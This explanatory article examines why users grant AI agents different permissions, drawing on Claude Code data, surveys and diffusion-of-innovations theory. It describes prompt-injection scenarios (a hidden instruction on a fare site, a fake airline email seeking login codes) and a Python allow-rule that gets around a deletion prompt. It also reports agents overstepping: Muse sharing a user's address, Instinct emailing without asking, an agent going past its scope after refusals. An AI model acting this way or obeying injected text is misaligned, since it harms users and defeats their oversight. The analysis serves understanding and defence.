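# Why security-minded users and early adopters give AI agents such different permissions

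## What does a person hand over when they give an AI agent access?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it do things like run commands, send messages or buy things for its user. To do this, it needs access to the user's accounts, files or devices. People give the same agent very different amounts of access. Some connect an inbox, a payment card and a whole computer, while others allow access to one folder and check every step.

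Joe Sullivan, Facebook's former chief security officer, is one of the cautious users. He booked a rental car through an agent but refused it any access to his Avis account, according to The News International's *Your new AI agent wants your passwords, should you say yes?* (2026). He advises people who are trying out several agents not to give them permanent access to email. Hed Kovetz, another security specialist, would love to have an agent pay his bills and order his shopping. Yet he trusts none of the commercial ones with his email, bank details or health records, as he explained in CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*

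Other people grant access quickly. In TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data*, published less than three weeks after Meta launched its agent Muse, the journalist Lance Ulanoff describes letting it find a message he had missed, draft a reply with him and send it. Grantham-Philips (2026) reports in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* that Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace and chose "always allow" when it requested access, which did not go well. Muse's own builders had gone further months earlier. Sheasha (2026) recalls in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that they gave it their inboxes, their calendars and a shell (a program for typing commands to a computer) and let it run unattended, "which didn't always work out as planned".

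None of these people is typical. Reviewers try new products for a living, and reporters tend to call security experts when they want a warning. The cases show how much users can differ, but they are weak evidence of how many users are at either extreme.

### From answering to acting

A chatbot returns text, and the user decides what to do with it. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang et al., 2026) gives the example of a software bug. A chatbot proposes a fix for the user to inspect, while an agent reads the code, edits the files, runs the tests and saves the result to the project under the user's credentials, meaning the passwords, tokens or keys that let it act as the user. The paper uses the term "run" for everything from the instruction to the outcome the user reads afterwards.

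An agent's mistakes are therefore more serious than a chatbot's. A chatbot that misreads a request gives a poor answer, but an agent can open files the user never meant to expose, use up a paid allowance or permanently delete work. Veronica Rivera, who studies security and privacy at Georgia Tech, told Grantham-Philips that using an agent is "similar to handing someone your keys and a to-do list". Both the agent's usefulness and its risk depend on what access the user grants. An agent has to open an inbox to tidy it, so the user can't get that help without accepting the risk.

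Much of what people know about AI agents' permissions comes from a few products. One is OpenClaw, an open-source agent first released in November 2025, which runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. By August 2026, more than 370,000 people had starred it on the code-sharing site GitHub, though people can star a project without running it.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reads and edits a software project's files and runs commands on the developer's machine. The developer can have it ask before it acts, save rules that allow some actions without asking, or turn the checks off.

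Muse, which Meta launched on 8 September 2026, is a consumer agent that works from a cloud computer and connects to services such as email and Instagram. It soon became the top free iPhone app in the United States, according to Azhar (2026), in *Your agent, whose interests?*

### The separate choices inside "access"

A permission defines what an agent is allowed to access or do, whether the user grants it in advance or while the agent works. Giving an agent access involves at least four decisions, though people often talk about it as one.

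The user chooses which accounts and files the agent can reach. Sometimes they hand over a credential directly. Cluley (2026) notes in *Smashing Security podcast #491* that Bank of America has asked its customers not to give their banking passwords to AI assistants. In other cases, they switch on a connector, a ready-made link to one service. Either way, the agent can also gain access to other people's information. Rivera points out that an agent reading someone's inbox also reads what friends and family wrote, though they never agreed to it.

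Access also includes what the agent may do with the things it can reach. Permission to read email is separate from permission to send it, and an agent that can view a calendar doesn't have to be able to delete appointments.

The user also decides whether the agent must ask before acting. With an approval prompt, the agent asks the user to allow or refuse a single action before taking it. Prompts interrupt the user, so most coding agents let the user save an allow-rule, which lets a class of actions run without a prompt. Under full auto-approve, no action waits for the user's approval. The crudest way to set this up is bypass mode, which switches off permission checks. Under automated review, which Claude Code calls auto mode, a second model allows or blocks each action in the user's place.

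Finally, an agent's access depends on where it runs. On the user's everyday computer, it may be able to reach saved passwords, private photos and websites where the user is already logged in. A sandbox, an isolated environment, limits what it can read or damage. Muse has a version of this built in. Sheasha says the agent works in a closed-off part of its cloud computer, never sees the user's real credentials, and reaches the outside world only through a checking layer that it cannot override. This makes passwords much harder to steal, but it does less to prevent the agent from using a connected account badly, since the user has authorised it to use that account.

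Robb's trouble came from two of these choices together. Muse could get his pickup address from his Marketplace profile, and "always allow" let it use the address without asking. Muse agreed to a sale, gave the buyer the address and, when the buyer arrived late at night, sent a message saying Robb was there. Robb knew nothing about it. He had assumed the agent would check with him before accepting an offer or sharing where he lived.

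Users and companies can disagree about what a user granted. The columnist Jason Aten reported that Muse watched notifications on his Mac, including private messages, without his permission to do so. A Meta spokesman replied that the feature works only after a user has turned on two settings, and Aten said he had turned on neither. Whoever is right, a record of the settings would show what the software had permission to do, but not whether the user understood those permissions.

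Withdrawing access later only partly solves the problem. A user can disconnect a credit card account, but Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told Grantham-Philips that an agent can take in the whole transaction history within seconds, and there is "no taking back" what it has already seen.

These settings matter to users. Ma and colleagues used a language model to classify 73,093 Reddit posts about first-hand use of OpenClaw. Posters were disproportionately concerned with the conditions around a run, such as its cost, what it could access, what records it kept, how the agent was installed and when it had to ask permission, compared with other parts of the agent. They were mostly satisfied with what the agent delivered but mostly dissatisfied with supervising it. Reddit posters are not a cross-section of users, and the study counts complaints and praise, not settings. Still, it suggests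 that checking an agent's work is a burden, which users can avoid by granting more permissions.

### One request, two grants

Suppose a user asks an agent for a return flight from Chicago to Lisbon for under $900. The user can withhold their credit card and airline login and finish the purchase by hand, although The News International lists both as things such an agent needs.

| Choice | Narrow grant | Broad grant |
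|---|---|---|
| Accounts and files | None; the user types in the dates and budget | Inbox, calendar, airline account, saved card |
| Actions | Search and compare fares | Search, buy, change bookings, send email |
| Asking first | The user checks the itinerary and pays | "Always allow" for every connected service |
| Where it runs | A fresh browser in a sandbox | The user's own computer, already logged in |

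With the narrow grant, the agent may pick the wrong Friday or miss a baggage charge. The user sees the itinerary before paying and has a fair chance of catching the mistake. If they don't notice it, they lose roughly the price of a ticket.

The other danger is prompt injection, which is text placed in a page, file or message to make an agent follow someone else's instructions. A fare site might contain a hidden instruction for any AI system that reads the page to recommend one seller. An agent without access to a card or inbox can do little worse than pass on that bad recommendation. But if the seller is a fraud and the user types in a card number, the user loses the money, and no setting on the agent would have prevented it.

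The agent can provide a better service with the broad grant. It can find the time of the ceremony in an old email, apply a forgotten voucher, and rebook at three in the morning if the airline cancels the flight. But if it chooses the wrong Friday, it will already have bought the ticket, which may be non-refundable. It might also cancel another trip that seems to clash, or send the cousin the wrong arrival time. Agents do make errors of this kind. Muse suggested that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set for another item he was selling.

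The broad grant also makes prompt injection much more serious, because anyone can email the user. An attacker could disguise a message as an airline notice and instruct the agent to forward the latest login code. Many services reset passwords by email, so an attacker who obtains those messages can take over accounts unrelated to the flight. The broad grant gives one agent private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out, while the narrow grant gives it very little beyond the strangers' text.

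Companies expect such attacks. Meta designed Muse on the assumption that the agent may be under attack, and it offers researchers up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects a single user. Researchers still found flaws, since fixed, through which one malicious web page could expose a user's private chats with Muse (The Hacker News, *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse*, 2026).

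Users have many options between the two columns. They could, for example, connect the airline account and a card with a low limit, leave out the inbox, and keep an approval prompt for the payment. Sullivan advises early users to "start narrow" in this way and widen access as they come to trust the agent.

### Early, careful and expert

"Security-minded" and "early adopter" describe different things about a person, so they don't divide users neatly into those who grant little access and those who grant a lot. An early adopter takes up a new product well before most of its eventual users. The sociologist Everett Rogers used the term more narrowly, for the second group to adopt. Security attitude is how much someone cares about security and intends to act on it, as measured by questionnaire. Security expertise is knowledge of how systems are attacked and protected, usually gained through work.

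Suppose a software engineer who spent five years fixing vulnerabilities at a payments company installs OpenClaw in the month of its release. She uses a different password for every account and reads permission screens to the end. She can also explain, step by step, how a sentence in an email might become a command on her laptop. She is an early adopter who is also careful and expert in security. She would hardly be unusual, since Krebs on Security (2026) described agents like OpenClaw as growing in popularity with developers and IT workers.

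It is hard to predict what access a given user will grant. She might put the agent on a spare laptop with a new email account, then turn off every approval prompt because she thinks the machine holds nothing worth stealing. Someone who counted only her approval prompts would call her reckless, even though she has been very careful about what the agent can reach. Or she might connect her real inbox, confident that she would notice a problem and could repair the damage.

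A person can also have one of these traits without the others. A retired teacher may download Muse on its first day with no special interest in security. A worried latecomer may care a great deal about security and still be unable to tell a dangerous prompt from a routine one. Neither being early nor knowing a lot determines how much access a person gives. Among the real cases, Sullivan has the expertise, was using agents by September 2026 and gave them little access. Muse's builders were its first users and understood the system better than any customer could, and they gave it access to their inboxes.

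### Why people choose differently

People may give the same agent different permissions because they stand to gain different amounts from it. Schneier on Security's *Building Trustworthy AI Agents* argues that a good assistant will need access to a person's most intimate interactions. Someone overwhelmed by email gains more from giving an agent access to their inbox than someone who gets five messages a day. If benefit explains the difference, the same person should grant more access for some tasks than for others.

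Differences in perceived risk could instead explain why people grant different permissions. Kovetz sees the benefit but refuses access because he thinks agents "could be taken advantage of" or go beyond their instructions. Robb's decision to grant access also depended on his view of the risk, since he wrongly believed the agent would ask first. If this explanation is right, two people with the same chores should still grant different permissions when they perceive different risks, and a change in what they believe about the agent should change what they allow.

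Habit may influence the permissions people give an agent more than caution or enthusiasm does. Someone who has clicked "allow" on phone apps for fifteen years may do the same for an agent without thinking about it. If so, defaults and the wording of a permission prompt should matter more than opinions about security.

If experience affects permissions, the access one person grants would change over time. A user may grant more after fifty runs without trouble, or less after a single bad one. Robb disconnected Muse from most of his apps after the stranger came to his house, but he expects agents to improve and says he would consider turning it back on.

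## What do users actually allow their agents to do?

A company that runs an agent can record which requests its users approve and which settings they save, but these records leave out the users' reasons. Outside researchers mostly have to survey people about what they would allow. Survey answers can include reasons, but people misjudge their own habits, and in some surveys the respondents have never used the agents in question.

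### Clicks and settings in Claude Code

The most detailed public records concern Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of approval prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes this difference as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex.

The 97% figure alone isn't enough to establish that. Most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, so a developer who read every one carefully would also approve most of them. Plans are also a poor comparison, because a developer may reject a plan just because they want a different design.

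A more informative test is to show people a request they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers weren't risking their own code, so they may have approved commands more readily than they would at work. Still, these results make it hard to treat an approval as evidence that someone considered the request.

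Saved settings matter more than single clicks because they also apply to later actions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users who ran Claude Code from the command line had manually written an allow-rule for shell commands. About 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

The 62% figure includes both people who once silenced prompts for a harmless command and people who switched off every check. The 25% figure counts sessions, so someone who opens ten a day counts ten times as much as someone who opens one, and experienced users turn to full auto-approve more often than beginners. Anthropic also doesn't report how many bypass sessions ran in a sandbox, where skipping prompts is much less dangerous.

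Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making automated review the default, so it had a reason to pick numbers that make prompts look ineffective. However, the figures cover people working on their own projects rather than survey volunteers, though all of them had chosen to use a programming agent.

### Why allowing Python allows almost anything

An allow-rule for `ls`, the command that lists the files in a folder, lets the agent do little else without asking. The rule `Bash(python:*)` allows any command that starts with "python" in Bash, a common shell, though it looks just as narrow.

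But the `python` command runs any program written in Python, and the agent writes the program. One line of code can delete a folder of photographs, or read a file of saved passwords and send it to a stranger's server. It can also run other shell commands, including ones the user never allowed.

A developer might require a prompt before every use of `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, but allow all Python commands so that the agent can run her tests without interrupting her. If the agent then uses `rm` to clear out an old folder, she sees a prompt. But it can also delete the folder without a prompt by running `python -c "import shutil; shutil.rmtree('old_data')"`. The agent might do this without trying to get around her, since Python is an ordinary tool for the job, but an attacker using prompt injection could choose that route deliberately. With Python allowed, the agent can do anything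 her own user account can do, except what a sandbox blocks.

Anthropic regards rules that allow Python or similar tools as essentially equivalent to allowing any shell command, and Claude Code ignores them in auto mode because they would let commands skip the second model's review. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command outright and another 43% have rules for Python or similar tools, but it doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active command-line users or only of those who wrote allow-rules by hand. If they are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule by hand wrote one that permits nearly anything. If they are shares of the people who wrote rules, about 24% of users wrote such a rule. Either way, many of these people probably just wanted their tests to run and may never have decided to let the agent read their passwords.

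### The limits that developers describe

Developers describe firmer limits when researchers ask them. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 about agents such as Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. They then based a survey on the interview findings. Of its 115 respondents, 107 answered the questions about permissions.

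| What respondents said about permissions | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| More likely to grant read-only access | 98.1% |
| More likely to grant access in a controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |
| More likely to grant access with a clearly bounded scope | 81.3% |
| Less likely to let the agent delete files | 69.2% |
| Less likely to grant a request that doesn't fit the task | 67.3% |
| Would never grant access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
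| Would never grant access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| Would never grant root access | 56.1% |
| Would never grant deletion | 23.4% |
| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Refuse blanket permission and want to be asked each time | 22.4% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

Root access means administrator control of the whole machine, which a user normally gets with the `sudo` command. One interviewee's rule was "You cannot sudo anything". Another, who had seen an agent ask to delete the entire C drive, prefers to do any necessary deletion personally and keeps backups.

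These limits are hard to reconcile with the settings in Claude Code. On an everyday computer, bypass mode or a Python rule lets the agent read the user's own files without asking, and those often include the sensitive data that most respondents say they would never share. Neither setting usually gives the agent root access, since `sudo` normally requires a password. To keep sensitive data from the agent, a developer who uses such settings has to store it elsewhere or run the agent in a sandbox. Several interviewees said they pay less attention to prompts because their agent works in a controlled environment.

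Others approve without reading for more ordinary reasons. One complained of having to click "every 10 seconds", which defeats the purpose of working faster. Another worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing similar requests again and again. A third said they had three hours to deliver some work, read none of the code, and shipped it once it passed a test.

Users who approve actions quickly can still keep control in other ways. About half of the respondents (50.5%) set limits before the agent starts, 52.3% check the result when it finishes, and 69.2% interrupt or redirect it when necessary. But 40.2% also let it run with little active monitoring. Checking afterwards works well when the developer can reverse a bad edit, but it does little to help once a password has left the machine.

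About 70% of respondents said they pay close attention to permissions, but fewer than half said they read the requests carefully. 33.6% admitted they had become less careful, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher. While 73% of respondents claimed to fully understand what their agents do, almost half of the interviewees described partial understanding or none.

Participation was voluntary and unpaid. The researchers recruited through professional contacts, social media and Reddit communities, and they warn that people with strong experiences or opinions about permissions may have been more likely to respond. Only agent users were eligible, so developers who refuse to use agents are missing. Some of the most permissive users may also be missing, because eight respondents skipped the permission questions after saying they had never noticed an agent asking for permission,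 and someone who always works in bypass mode might well give that answer.

Even when users describe their limits honestly and accurately, the agent may not stay within them. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. Another refused several requests while debugging with Codex, after which the agent stopped asking and continued with a new approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether that approach respected the refusals.

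### What people would delegate at home

Programmers can easily say they would never show a coding agent their email, because they rarely need to. The choice is harder for people who want help with daily life. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults between April and July 2026. Each person judged nine tasks from a pool of 45, one from each area of life. The main question for each task was how much of it they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

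Travel had the highest average, at 2.40, followed closely by communication at 2.37. Mental health and emotional support had the lowest, at 1.51. Across all areas, respondents would delegate the entire task in 15% of answers and none of it in 16%. Opinion on personal finance was split, with 17% willing to delegate the whole task and 18.7% none of it.

In a quarter of the answers about communication (25.3%), respondents handed over the entire task, although most of the developers in the other survey would never let an agent into their email. The two groups differ, and some communication tasks require much less than access to an inbox. The questions also differed, since Salerno and colleagues asked about access and Wheeler and colleagues asked about tasks. People may well agree to the help without thinking through the access it requires.

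Trust was the strongest predictor of how much people would delegate. Each additional point of trust in the agent on a five-point scale was associated with about half a point more delegation, with the other ratings held constant. People also delegated more if they had already used AI for the same task or expected savings, and less if they feared that automation would make life less fulfilling.

Concern about privacy had no measurable effect once the model accounted for the other factors (0.003 points, 95% confidence interval −0.036 to 0.043). It could still matter indirectly. If worries about data reduce people's trust in an agent, and lower trust makes them delegate less, a model that holds trust constant will hide that effect.

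Many participants wanted the agent to do much of the work while they kept the final decision. One asked it to find times for an appointment but "ask for my approval before confirming". Wheeler and colleagues emphasise this wish, although only 8.8% of the written answers they could classify included an explicit request for such control. Participants were asked how the AI should do the task, so those who didn't mention approval may still have expected to give it.

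No agent was involved, so participants could hand over a task without connecting an account or risking money. All of them had used AI before, and 62% had a positive view of it. People who avoid AI might delegate less.

Far more people refused when asked a blunter question. *Survey reveals where most of you draw the line* (Horne, 2026) describes a poll asking readers of Android Authority, a technology site, whether they would give a large language model full access to their computer. Of those who responded, 43% refused because of security concerns, and another 27% weren't interested. About a quarter would agree if the system were properly secured, and fewer than 4% had no worries.

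The poll ran in the site's coverage of OpenClaw, which also described how prompt injection could make the agent use its access against its user. Readers chose whether to vote, and most of those who did voted in February 2026, months before Muse existed. The wording also left out partial access. A reader who refused might still be willing to connect a calendar, and one who was "not interested" may have had no use for an agent.

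### Asking for control, then approving

Those polls and the Claude Code figures could differ entirely because they cover different people. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) avoids this problem by recording both the rules people set and what they then approved. Its 113 participants, who did not have professional software backgrounds, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested.

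One group of 35 people first set rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each action, they could tell the agent to go ahead, ask first or never do it. They chose "ask first" for 114 of their 140 rules, which looks like a strong preference for control.

During the simulated day, however, 148 of the 245 unrequested actions in this group (about 60%) went ahead. Participants approved 133 of those when prompted, and their "allow" rules let through the other 15. A second group, which set no rules and approved or refused each action individually, blocked about 20 percentage points more of the unrequested actions.

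Yan calls this a gap between preference and commitment. People who chose "ask" put off the decision, then usually said yes. Some approvals may have been sensible, because an action can go beyond the request and still be welcome. Participants may also have been more relaxed because no real money or messages were at stake. Still, the result weakens the idea that people who ask for control will use it to stop an agent from going too far.

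Real users can feel this tension too. The technology journalist Sanuj Bhatia spent about a month using Instinct, a personal agent made by Spear Street Technology, to manage his email, track flights and handle daily tasks. In *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, Bhatia (2026) calls it incredibly useful but says he worries about its privacy. These views are consistent if he thinks the help is worth the risk. A survey that recorded only his worry would give a poor idea of what he let the agent do.

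### Taking access back

Some early users have granted agents access and then changed their minds. Instinct, an AI assistant open only to selected testers in August 2026, connects to email, messages and calendars, and can use audio, location and screen data, according to SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns amid praise*. Testers praised what it could do, but some raised privacy concerns.

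One of the testers was Katie Jacobs Stanton, the founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures. According to her account in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported problems with AI systems, Instinct sent an email without checking with her first. The message was harmless, but she said this broke her trust, and she disconnected her email. Robb similarly cut back Muse's access after it acted without asking him. Spear Street Technology later said it had made changes to prevent some actions.

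These cases can't show how common withdrawal is. Stanton and Robb spoke publicly about what happened to them, but a tester who quietly kept or removed an inbox connection would leave no public trace. Instinct's testers had also sought out or accepted early access to an unfinished product, so they may have been unusually willing to connect their accounts.

Disconnecting an account also doesn't always stop an agent from using its data. After a tester named Vo switched off Instinct's connection to Google, the agent still acted on copies of earlier emails it had kept for later searches. According to the AI Incident Database, the last stored email dated from before the disconnection, so Instinct probably hadn't gone on reading the account.

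## Why might the first users of a new technology grant more?

Most people who could use an AI agent don't use one yet. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that by June 2026, fewer than 1% of people active on ChatGPT or Codex with a personal account had used Codex in the previous 28 days. On business accounts, the share was 17.3%. People who connect an inbox or switch off approval prompts today therefore belong to a small group that started early, and whatever made them start early might also lead them to grant agents more permissions.

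In *Diffusion of Innovations*, Rogers (1983) brought together decades of research on how new ideas and products spread, much of it about farmers deciding whether to try a new seed or weedkiller. His theory gives several reasons why early users might grant more access, and a few why they might not.

### Five groups cut from one curve

People often hear about an innovation from someone who already uses it. Adoption therefore starts slowly, speeds up as users tell others, and slows again when few people remain to persuade. A chart of how many people adopt each year usually looks roughly like a normal, bell-shaped curve. Rogers divided this curve using the mean adoption date and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the dates vary.

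| Group | Share | When they adopt | Rogers's word for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovators | 2.5% | More than two standard deviations before the mean | Venturesome |
| Early adopters | 13.5% | One to two standard deviations before | Respectable |
| Early majority | 34% | Up to one standard deviation before | Deliberate |
| Late majority | 34% | Up to one standard deviation after | Skeptical |
| Laggards | 16% | More than one standard deviation after | Traditional |

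Suppose farmers adopt a new seed an average of ten years after it goes on sale, with a standard deviation of three years. The innovators plant it before year four, the early adopters between years four and seven, and the laggards after year thirteen.

The boundaries between adopter categories are a convention. Rogers treated innovativeness, meaning how early someone adopts compared with others around them, as a continuous scale. Nobody can draw the boundaries for agents yet, because they depend on the mean adoption date, which will change as more people adopt. The individuals using Codex in June 2026 were innovators if every ChatGPT user eventually takes up something like it, but many of them were already in the early majority if only 2% ever do.

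### Five attributes, applied to agent access

Rogers also identified five attributes of an innovation that affect how fast it spreads. Their effect depends on how potential users perceive them, even if experts disagree with those users.

Relative advantage is how much better an innovation seems than what it replaces. An agent's advantage often grows with its access, since an agent that can read an inbox and send replies saves more time than one that drafts text for its user to paste. In *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026) compared similar tasks in two products from the AI company Perplexity, a search tool and a more autonomous agent called Computer. The agent did substantially more of the work and reduced the time the tasks took. The study compared products rather than permission settings, but the result suggests that users lose some of this benefit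 when they only let an AI system answer questions. People who expect a large benefit may also judge the risk to be smaller.

Rogers noted that people are especially slow to adopt preventive innovations, such as seat belts and insurance, because the reward comes at some unknown future time, if at all. A sandbox or a separate email account for the agent is such a precaution. It takes an evening to set up, and if it works, the user sees no difference. Early users may therefore adopt an agent long before they adopt the safeguards for it.

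Relative advantage also includes prestige. Rogers's example is the Harvestore, a navy-blue silo that cost $30,000 to $70,000 and was easy to see from the road. Most agricultural experts recommended cheaper silos, yet some farmers owned two Harvestores. Someone who posts about an agent that worked through the night may win similar admiration, but less if they had to get up to approve each step. Rogers suspected that researchers underestimate this motive because people are reluctant to admit it.

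Compatibility is how well an innovation fits a person's values, past experience and needs. People judge new things by familiar ones, sometimes wrongly. Farmers in a Colombian community put chemical fertiliser on top of their potato seed, as they had done with manure, and damaged the seed. Robb made a similar mistake when he assumed that Muse would check with him before accepting an offer, as a human assistant probably would. A programmer who has always run scripts with the full powers of her account may see nothing new in letting an agent do the same. An agent's request for that access could alarm a bank employee trained never to share a password.

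Complexity, the difficulty of understanding and using an innovation, slows adoption. Installing OpenClaw and connecting it to a chat app takes some skill, which probably keeps many people from starting. But once someone has started, granting broad permissions is often easier than granting narrow ones. Choosing "Always allow" takes a single click, while writing rules that let an agent run tests but not delete photographs takes time and knowledge.

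Trialability is how easily people can try an innovation on a small scale. For example, a user can try an agent in one folder and stop if it goes badly. Broad access is harder to try safely, because changing a leaked password doesn't take back whatever someone copied before the change.

The last attribute is observability, or how visible the results are to other people. An agent's successes are much easier to see than its failures. A user can show friends a finished program or a booked trip the same day, while a stolen credential may go unnoticed for months.

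Most of these attributes make broad access attractive to someone who already wants to use an agent. Trialability is the main one that counts against broad access, but it may not deter people much, since Rogers reported weaker evidence for trialability and observability than for the other three.

*Understanding Diffusion of Innovations*, a guide to the theory, credits Rogers with the claim that these five qualities determine between 49% and 87% of the variation in the adoption of new products. Because that variation is between products, the qualities can help explain why one product spreads faster than another, but not why one person grants more access than their neighbour. For their choices to differ, the two people must see the qualities differently or have different amounts at stake.

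### Who can afford a mistake

Rogers described the typical innovator as someone who "desires the hazardous, the rash, the daring, and the risky". He also thought innovators need enough money to absorb the loss when an innovation fails and the ability to understand and apply complex technical knowledge.

An agent might delete a folder or make a mistaken purchase. A consultant who backs up her files every night and gives the agent a card with a low limit can recover from either mistake. If she lets the agent delete files without asking, she risks spending an hour restoring them. With the same setting, someone who keeps the only copy of their family photographs on the laptop the agent uses risks losing them permanently. The two could be equally nervous about agents and still choose different permissions, because a mistake would do the consultant much less harm.

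Money and skill don't cover every loss, however. No backup can make a private message private again.

People with little to lose might be as willing to try a new technology as people who can afford a loss. The anthropologist Frank Cancian argued that when an innovation is new and uncertain, people of lower-middle status adopt it sooner than people of upper-middle status, who have more to lose. Rogers reports that this pattern appeared in 23 of 49 sets of data on farming, so the evidence is mixed. If Cancian was right, a student with an empty bank account and a new laptop might connect everything to an agent sooner than a prosperous accountant would.

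In Rogers's theory, early adopters are the second group to take up a technology, and they are less bold than the first. Others ask them for advice, and they keep people's respect by choosing carefully. If this holds for agents, the most permissive settings should be more common among the first 2.5% of users than among the next 13.5%.

Early users might also grant more because of timing, even if they aren't especially fond of risk. Innovators hear about new things sooner and take less time to decide, so they choose an agent's permissions before many other people have reported what went wrong.

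### Does being early explain anything?

A critic could say that adopter groups only describe when people adopted. Suppose a woman installs an agent in its first month. If "innovator" just means someone who installs early, calling her an innovator doesn't explain why she installed it early or why she chose the permissions she did.

Rogers accepted part of this criticism. He wrote that most research on the five attributes had been "postdiction" instead of prediction, because researchers asked people about an innovation after they had adopted it. Someone who has used an agent happily for a year may recall that it looked safe from the start. Rogers also warned that wealth and education are associated with early adoption but don't necessarily cause it. For example, the first farmers to plant a profitable seed may be rich because they planted it first.

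Researchers can measure people's willingness to try new information technology before they adopt it, using a short questionnaire that Ritu Agarwal and Jayesh Prasad published in 1998. Agarwal and Prasad called this willingness personal innovativeness in information technology. Respondents rate their agreement with four statements, such as that they like to experiment with new technologies and that they are usually the first among their peers to try them. A researcher could hand out the questionnaire in January and see whether high scorers are quicker to install an agent released in March, which could turn out to be false.

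But these statements are about trying things. A person can love to experiment and always do it on a spare laptop with nothing on it, so a high score doesn't by itself predict that someone will give an agent broad access.

### The rollout at Microsoft

Researchers can also record in advance what a person's colleagues are doing. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) did this in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, a study of tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft. Their adoption analysis covered software engineers who could use Copilot CLI, a coding agent from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, but had not used it before 5 January 2026. For each week until 29 April, they recorded who first opened it. They compared these engineers with the others by what their colleagues had done in the previous 14 days and what they themselves had done before January. Their model allowed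 for differences between weeks and between divisions of the company.

They also checked who kept using the agent, which they defined as using it on at least 5 of the first 14 days.

| Engineer's situation, compared with having none of it | Odds of first use | Odds of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Over a quarter of skip-level peers used the agent | +216% | +66% |
| Direct manager used it | +82% | +22% |
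| Had used Copilot in a code editor on 60 or more days | +83% | 12–15% lower |
| Had created two or more pull requests a week | +34% | +31% |

Skip-level peers are engineers who report to the same manager's manager, and a pull request is a proposed change to a project's code. The percentages describe odds, not probabilities. If an engineer with no such peers had a 2% chance of starting in a given week, a 216% increase in the odds would raise that chance to about 6%.

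These results partly answer the charge of circularity, because what colleagues did in one fortnight helped predict who would start the following week. Seniority and years at the company mattered much less. Engineers may copy their peers, but similar people also tend to work together and might have started anyway. Murphy-Hill and colleagues point out that they can't separate these two explanations with their data. A manager who uses a tool may also be telling the team to use it.

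The closest measure of interest in new AI tools in these records is previous use of Copilot in an editor. People who had used it were more likely to try the agent but less likely to continue. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that this is because they already had a familiar tool to return to. Continuing to use an agent is different from giving it more access, but the result is a reason not to treat early interest as a sign of deeper commitment, since someone who tries every new tool may give each one very little access.

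The sample is weak evidence about the boldest users. It leaves out everyone who had used Copilot CLI before January, who were probably the closest Microsoft had to innovators. It also concerns a tool that an employer approved and supplied for work, so the engineers using it didn't have to decide whether to risk their personal bank accounts.

### Who used Perplexity's agent

Perplexity's records cover people who made that choice for themselves. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) studied millions of users of Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent. They counted a request as agentic when the agent took control of the browser or acted in an outside application such as email or a calendar.

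Perplexity gave Comet to a first group of users on 9 July 2025 and opened it to everyone on 2 October. On average, users in the first group were twice as likely to use the agent as those who got access on 2 October, and they made nine times as many agentic requests per person. This looks like strong support for the idea that early users hand over more to agents.

However, much of the difference may come from how long each group had to make requests. The study counted requests until 22 October, which gave the first group up to fifteen weeks and the last group no more than three. People who used the agent at a constant rate would make about five times as many requests in fifteen weeks as in three.

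Price also complicates the comparison. The first group was made up of people paying $200 a month for Perplexity's top subscription and some people from a waiting list. This group fits Rogers's picture of wealthy innovators only because Perplexity sold early access. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that who was in the early group depended on the company's rollout plan.

Other patterns in the data resemble Rogers's. Countries with higher incomes and more years of education had more agent users per person. Technical work mattered less than one might expect, since people in digital technology made up 28% of the agent's users and 26% of Comet's users overall. People in marketing and sales were 7% of Comet's users but made 10.5% of the agentic requests.

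Early users of AI products don't always fit one type. *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (Yan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) examined 31 million users of the Chinese travel platform Ctrip, about 6% of whom had tried its AI assistant. The share was 10.7% among people aged 50 or over and 4.6% among those under 24, and it was slightly higher for women than for men. Adopters also spent more than twice as long logged in, which may mean only that they saw the assistant's icon more often. The assistant answers travel questions in a chat, so trying it required far less trust than connecting an inbox. Still, the result suggests the first users of an AI product may be a company's most loyal customers rather than the people most excited by technology.

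### From starting to granting

All these studies show who starts using an AI product, and some show how much they use it. None shows that early users grant more access than later ones.

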